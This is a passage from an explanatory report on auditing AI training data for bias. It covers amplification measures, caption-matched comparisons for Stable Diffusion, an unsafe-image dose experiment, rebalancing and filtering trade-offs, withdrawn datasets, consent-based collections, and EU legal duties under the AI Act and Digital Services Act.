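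The correlation also does not establish the cause. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, and Girrbach and colleagues assumed that LAION-5B's associations resemble those of LAION-400M. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) also points out that Stable Diffusion interprets prompts with a text encoder from CLIP, which has its own, unpublished training data. If the same stereotype was common in both sets of data, the generator could have acquired it from either one.

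### Bias amplification

Bias amplification occurs when a model's skew exceeds the skew in its data. Popularity bias in recommenders is one example.

A model can amplify a bias by choosing the most likely answer for each picture. Suppose 66 of 100 pictures of people cooking show women. In 60 of the pictures the person is easy to see, and the model correctly labels 40 women and 20 men. The other 40 pictures are blurry, and show 26 women and 14 men. Since most cooks in the training data are women, "woman" is the best guess for each blurry picture, and the model labels all 40 as women. In total, it labels 80% of the cooks as women, although only 66% are.

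Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the measure that later work built on. They trained a model to identify what people in photographs were doing and whether they were men or women. For each activity, they took the gender that was in the majority in the training data and calculated:

amplification = that gender's share in the predictions − its share in the training data

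Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the predictions, an amplification of 18 percentage points. Amplification averaged 5.0 points across activities, and 3.6 points in a second test on objects that appeared with people. It averaged 7.2 points for activities in which one gender had at least 70% of the training examples.

### Corrections to the measure

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that this measure could give the wrong sign. In the object data, 56% of the pictures with ovens showed men, so the measure treated ovens as associated with men. But men outnumbered women by about 2.5 to 1 overall, so they were underrepresented in the oven pictures. The model then lowered men's share of those pictures by another 10 points, which strengthened the stereotype, but the measure recorded the change as a reduction in bias.

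The measure also mixed up two kinds of error. Men's share of the pictures with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model might have been seeing keyboards wherever it saw men, or seeing men wherever it saw keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two:

| Question | True share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| How many pictures of men contain a keyboard? | 0.32% | 0.20% |
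| How many pictures with a keyboard show a man? | 70% | 78% |

The model found too few keyboards in pictures of men, so the amplification came from how it labelled gender. The directional measure separates the two effects.

The model labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%. Moving the cutoff for "man" until the two shares matched reduced the overall amplification, on the original measure, from 4.0 points to 0.1, without any change to the training data or the trained model.

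*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) and *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) compare a model's predictions with the test set's true labels rather than the training set's. This separates the model's effect from any difference between the two sets. The second study warns that zero amplification means only that the predictions are as biased as the labels. A perfectly accurate model has zero amplification even if the data reflect discrimination, so the measure cannot show whether a system is fair.

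### Comparing prompts with the right captions

Some apparent amplification comes from comparing a model with the wrong part of its data. Seshadri and colleagues compared the gender split for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion's training images and in images generated from four simple prompts. They measured how much further the generated images were from an even split:

amplification = |% women generated − 50| − |% women in training − 50|

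Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so the distance from an even split grew by 15 points, from 25 to 40. But in the training images, 40% of the engineers were women when the caption stated a gender, and 10% were when it did not. The prompts never stated a gender, so the generated images matched the training images whose captions didn't either.

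The reason is that caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated a gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The more closely the captions resembled the prompts, the smaller the measured amplification:

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those that do not state a gender | 8.66 |
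| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt that do not state a gender | 4.35 |

When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates the model's amplification, because many of those captions specified a gender. For captions that did not, amplification was 2.05 points. All these averages exclude occupations whose skew changed direction between the data and the generated images.

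Whatever the explanation, people who type "engineer" into the generator still see 10% women. An auditor who counted every engineer in the dataset would have expected 25%, so it is better to count the captions that most resemble what users will type. Small changes in wording can also change the results, as when "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

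### The unsafe-image dose experiment

In 2026, Friedrich and colleagues directly tested whether unsafe training images, such as violent or sexual ones, cause an image generator to produce unsafe images. They trained models on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, keeping the architecture, training settings and number of training steps the same. They then generated 10,000 images with each model, 9,000 from adversarial prompts designed to elicit unsafe images and 1,000 from harmless prompts.

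| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts | Unsafe outputs, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs, but only for adversarial prompts, and the effect leveled off after 5%. Three other safety classifiers showed much the same pattern, although they flagged different numbers of images as unsafe overall.

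The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When a dataset of 7.94 million images included 96,000 unsafe ones, 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe, compared with 26.2% when the same 96,000 were in a dataset of 1 million. Reducing the unsafe share of the smaller dataset to 1.2%, the same as in the larger one, lowered the rate to 21.5%, which was not significantly different from 20.6%. Training for twice as long on a dataset with 0.6% unsafe images barely changed the rate, although it doubled the model's exposure to each unsafe image.

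Unsafe images made up 1.2% of the training data and 20.6% of the outputs, which Friedrich and colleagues call a 17-fold amplification. This is misleading, since nine-tenths of the prompts were meant to produce unsafe images, and the model trained without images flagged as unsafe still produced them 16.6% of the time. Including the flagged images raised the rate by about 4 percentage points.

The remaining 16.6% is harder to explain. The filter may have missed some unsafe images, so the researchers trained another model only on images that all four classifiers labeled safe. The rate fell to 13.6%. It was 23.1% when they trained on real photographs instead of AI-generated images, even though the photographs had passed the original filter. The researchers suspect that the generator can combine harmless elements into something unsafe.

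The experiment has limits. Friedrich and colleagues duplicated unsafe images to reach the two highest doses, and they tested only one family of models. The experiment also covered only harmful content, and a model may learn stereotypes differently.

### Retraining on rebalanced data

Three other groups have changed how training data portray people. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models, some on original data and some on data in which they had balanced men and women and removed the link between gender and occupation. They measured representation bias, a tendency to favor "man" or "woman" for pictures that give no reason to choose either, and association bias, a tendency to link occupations with one gender.

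Balancing occupations reduced both representation bias and association bias, but not enough to make the models behave fairly, possibly because stereotypes can return through related objects. A model may link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers therefore also balanced objects such as computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias further but left association bias worse than balancing occupations alone did, probably because the algorithm could not meet so many requirements at once.

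In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of the training of OLMo 2, a language model whose developers have published its data and intermediate versions. They swapped the pronouns in training documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, for example changing "he" to "she" where the profession was mostly male. They then asked the models whom the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design".

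The experiment measured gender bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradicted it. This difference was lower in both the smaller and the larger model than in versions retrained on the original text. The experiment covered only an early part of training, so it does not show how much of the improvement would have lasted.

A model can also change because the new dataset is larger or smaller, whatever its content. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, controlled for this in small models that learn from about 100 million words:

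| Change to the text | Effect on bias | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a copy of every gendered sentence with the gender reversed | Clear reduction | Duplicating random sentences gave only a small reduction |
| Deleting toxic and hateful sentences | Significant reduction | Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced bias less |
| Having another AI model rewrite the toxic sentences | Surprisingly small reduction | None |
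| Randomly swapping references to gender and race | Larger reduction than from reversing gender | None |

The first two controls indicate that the content of the sentences mattered. The rewriting may have helped so little because it introduced the other model's biases. Trhlik and colleagues measured bias by testing whether a model preferred a stereotyped phrase or sentence to its opposite, but such tests correlate only weakly with how models behave in real tasks. They recommend confirming promising results on larger models.

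### How later training masks or changes bias

Before releasing a model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested whether the order of the data matters by switching between balanced and original data partway through training. Representation bias depended heavily on whichever data came last, even if that was only the final 10%. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came first or last. A short round of fine-tuning could therefore make a model look balanced in representation while leaving most of its occupational stereotypes in place.

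Some methods try to remove gender from the lists of numbers a trained model produces, without changing the model. Trhlik and colleagues cite evidence that these methods often only mask bias, because more flexible tests can still detect what they seemed to remove.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the benefits of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their image generators on a small collection of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had rated safe. The rate of unsafe outputs still rose for every model, including from 16.6% to 25.3% for the one trained without flagged images. The models may have learned from these pictures to produce more realistic images, including unsafe ones. Filtering still had some effect, though the gap in unsafe outputs between the models trained on 0% and 9.6% unsafe images narrowed from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

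### Are data the main cause?

These experiments are the basis for treating data as the main way to change a model's behavior. Changing the text or images changed how the models behaved, and two of the controls showed that the particular content mattered. Much of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification disappeared when researchers compared it with similar captions. Model size seemed to matter less. When Friedrich and colleagues tripled it, the rate of unsafe outputs fell only from 20.6% to 19.7% with the original data, and from 16.6% to 16.3% with the filtered data.

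Others emphasize the choices developers make about the model. Wang and Russakovsky argue that amplification results from the algorithm and cannot be blamed on the dataset alone, and their cutoff experiment supports them. This is also why Suresh and Guttag count learning bias as a separate source of harm. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, replacing the text encoder did more than filtering the images:

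| | Original images (1.2% unsafe) | Filtered images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 20.6% unsafe outputs | 16.6% |
| Encoder designed to suppress unsafe concepts | 13.0% | 9.6% |

But the encoders also learned from data, so some of the apparent model effect may come from a dataset the auditor never saw.

The settings people use to generate images also affect how biased the images are. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and changed only the number of steps it took to produce each picture. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women ranged from about one in 20 to one in 77. In smaller models, a setting that controls how closely an image follows the prompt could make the outputs either less or more biased than the training data. However, Roos and colleagues accept that changing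 such settings cannot eliminate bias.

The effect of biased data depends on how people use the model, so nobody can attribute a fixed percentage of a model's bias to its data. In the dose experiment, raising the share of unsafe training images from 0% to 5% increased the rate of unsafe outputs by 10 percentage points for adversarial prompts but did not increase it for harmless ones. An auditor with access to the finished model should therefore test it with the prompts and settings its users are likely to choose.

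## Acting on the findings

An audit of the engineering company's CVs might find that few senior applicants are women and that recruiters rated women unfairly. The company must then decide whether to repair the dataset, limit its use or abandon it. Even a repair that addresses the source of the fault can be expensive or create new problems.

| Action | What it can address | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
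| Collect more data | Too few examples of a group | Money, time and intrusion into people's lives |
| Reweight or resample | An unbalanced mix of groups | Less precise results and no new information |
| Relabel | Wrong or unfair labels | Skilled work by people who may share the old prejudices |
| Filter | Harmful content | Loss of harmless material, often about particular groups |
| Restrict use | Uses that the data do not suit | Hard to enforce once people have copies |
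| Publish the finding | Users who do not know about a fault | The fault remains |
| Withdraw the dataset | Faults too serious or widespread to repair | Loss of useful data, while old copies keep circulating |

Díaz and colleagues advise choosing a response based on what the dataset is for, why someone is auditing it and how far development has gone. Collecting more data is easier to justify for a benchmark, because teams will use it repeatedly. Developers of a large general-purpose model often can't predict how a change to its training data will affect it, and retraining to find out is expensive. An outside auditor who can't alter the data can still publish a warning or advise against certain uses.

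Collecting more data can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Orr and Crawford warn of "predatory inclusion", in which a team gathers data on a marginalized group for a system that will be used against that group. More photographs of Black people might make police face recognition more accurate for them, but might also help police track communities they already watch closely.

Relabelling takes skilled people's time. If two engineers each spent ten minutes on every one of the 1,000 CVs, they would need about 330 hours in total, so it makes sense to check a sample first.

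### What reweighting costs

Reweighting makes some examples count for more than others. Suppose a dataset has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and a team wants both groups to have equal influence. It gives each person in group A a weight of 500/900, or about 0.556, and each person in group B a weight of 5. Each group's weights then add up to 500.

The cost shows up in the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average:

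effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Here the sum of the weights is 1,000, and the sum of their squares is 900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5², or about 2,778. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,778 = 360. If a model errs on 10% of people in each group, the margin of error on the average grows from about 1.9 percentage points to 3.1.

Resampling also reduces the effective sample size. Repeating the group B records so that each person appears nine times gives 1,800 records, but the effective sample size is still 360. Discarding 800 people from group A leaves only 200 people in total. Finding 200 new people for group B and then reweighting would raise the effective sample size to 900, so a modest amount of new data can help far more than any resampling or reweighting of the existing data.

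Weights also magnify labeling mistakes. Each person in group B counts nine times as much as each person in group A, so a wrong label in group B also counts nine times as much as one in group A.

### How filtering can remove the people it was meant to protect

A team building an image generator has good reasons to remove sexual images from its training data. The generator might otherwise produce them unprompted, and people often publish such images without the performers' consent. But Díaz and colleagues found that filtering sexual images out of LAION-400M could remove nearly half the instances of some terms for queer people.

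Suppose a term appears in 1,000 of a million captions. If a filter removes 480 of those captions and 5% of the rest, the term's share of the dataset falls from 0.10% to 0.055%. The remaining images might portray the group better, but the model would have only about half as many to learn from.

After filtering, the team could add other images of the group. It could also keep the sexual content and tag it, so that a model learns to recognize it and developers can limit how often the model produces it. Tagging keeps more of the data, but it doesn't help people who never agreed to have their pictures used.

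A repaired dataset needs another audit. Paullada and colleagues describe VQA-CP, a collection of questions about pictures that researchers rearranged to stop models from relying on shortcuts. Other researchers found that randomly generated answers did well on it. Paullada and colleagues also cite evidence that removing misleading cues can make a model less accurate. Some of that loss may be harmless if the same cues helped models score well on the old test set.

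### What happened to Tiny Images, ImageNet and LAION-5B

In 2020, the researchers who built 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the whole dataset and asked people to delete the copies they had downloaded.

ImageNet's makers kept their dataset but removed about 94% of its categories for people, leaving 158. According to Undark's *Limits to Growth*, they judged 1,593 of the removed categories potentially offensive and removed the rest because they did not describe anything visible in a photograph.

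Kate Crawford, whose work with the artist Trevor Paglen had exposed ImageNet's offensive labels, objected that technology companies and researchers typically respond to deep conceptual problems by deleting a few bad labels. Her objection is only partly fair to ImageNet's makers, who also removed more than 1,000 inoffensive categories because nobody could judge them from a picture. In doing so, they conceded much of the conceptual criticism.

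LAION-5B stayed offline from December 2023 until August 2024, when LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version without the links that its safety check had matched. Other dataset makers can compare their collections with the new release, as MONET's makers did. But cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it.

### Withdrawn datasets that people still use

About a dozen datasets disappeared from the internet around 2019 after researchers, activists and journalists exposed problems with them. They included MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, and DukeMTMC, which came from 14 hours of video of a busy crossing at Duke University.

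Undark cites a Princeton study which found that researchers used and cited versions of both datasets hundreds of times after they were withdrawn. Some of these researchers worked on tracking people who change clothes or are partly hidden from view. Before DukeMTMC was withdrawn, the organizations citing it included suppliers of surveillance technology that the Chinese government used against Uyghurs.

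Derivatives make the problem worse because someone may use a modified version of a dataset without knowing where it came from. Paullada and colleagues argue that a central register of withdrawn datasets would not be enough, since researchers also need training and incentives to consult it. A withdrawal notice that names known derivatives would at least help conscientious researchers check the data they use.

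### Collecting images with consent

A dataset maker can avoid some of these problems by asking people's permission first. In 2021 Facebook released Casual Conversations, a collection of videos and images of 3,100 people from varied racial and ethnic backgrounds. Facebook paid the participants, who can opt out at any time. The manager in charge told Undark that this took more money, time and work than mass collection, partly because the team has to keep track of who opts out. He also argued that a dataset needs fewer people if it shows them from many angles and in many lighting conditions.

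Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025, applies this approach to testing. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who gave consent, received payment and can withdraw. They also described themselves, so an auditor doesn't have to guess their identity from their appearance.

FHIBE is a test set and is far too small to replace web collections for training image generators. It averages about 24 people per country or territory. If a model errs on 10% of them, the margin of error for one country is roughly 12 percentage points, so FHIBE is better suited to comparing large groups. Asking for consent also does not make a sample representative, since some people refuse.

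### Legal duties in December 2026

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will make parts of a dataset audit a legal duty, but that duty has not yet begun. Developers of high-risk systems that learn from data will have to examine the data for biases likely to threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. They will also have to identify gaps in the data, take steps to prevent and reduce those biases, and ensure that the data is "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The article sets no minimum share for any group and no maximum gap, so developers will still have to choose and defend a standard.

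The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the engineering company's supplier starts selling a screening model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, Article 10 may never apply to the model.

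The same regulation widened the permission to use sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias. This permission, in the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, now covers companies that build or use any AI system or model. It applies only where using the data is strictly necessary, and they must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and keep them secure.
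- Only authorized people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The company deletes the data after correcting the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The European Commission proposed a looser test of necessity, but lawmakers restored the strict one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Sensitive data include ethnicity, health and sexual orientation but not gender, so the engineering company would need this permission to compare applicants by ethnicity but not by gender. The ban on sharing could make it hard to bring in an outside auditor, and the deletion rule could make audits hard to repeat. For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a explicitly creates no duty to look for bias.

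Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for this summary. The template covers the main data sources, including public datasets, web pages and user data, and the steps taken to remove illegal content. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* explains that the Commission asks for a narrative account rather than technical detail to protect trade secrets. An auditor could use such a summary to trace sources, but not to measure how the data portray a group.

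The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since August 2025, while older models have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The EU could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

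Large recommenders come under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Article 37 requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform complies with the law, including its duty to assess risks such as discrimination. This audit is much broader than an audit of an interaction log.

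Article 40 lets approved researchers use a platform's internal data to study such risks. They apply through a national regulator and must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets. Detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Researchers could request records of what a platform showed its users, which most public datasets lack.

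### Do audits lead to change?

Critics complain that organizations can publish or commission an audit and carry on as before. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) describe one version of this, "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to legitimize its practices and neglect its responsibilities. They feared the Digital Services Act would encourage it because the law lacked concrete guidance. They propose that auditors test specific scenarios, such as whether a timeline shows too much content about self-harm to a young adult in crisis. A platform would find it harder to pass such a test with general assurances.

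Some audits clearly led to change. Tiny Images, ImageNet and LAION-5B were changed or withdrawn after outsiders exposed their faults, and the maker of the health program worked with its auditors on a better label. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies named in Gender Shades about a year later. The companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that naming companies puts pressure on them, but there were no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so the study can't show how much they had improved without being named.

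Audits do not always lead to lasting change. DukeMTMC remained in use after its withdrawal, and British police chiefs reversed a correction within a month. The effect of an audit is also hard to separate from the effect of publicity, since many withdrawals followed critical news coverage. Nobody has a complete list of audits that led to nothing, so nobody can tell from the famous successes how often audits work.

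The Digital Services Act requires a platform whose audit result is not fully positive to set out within one month how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so.
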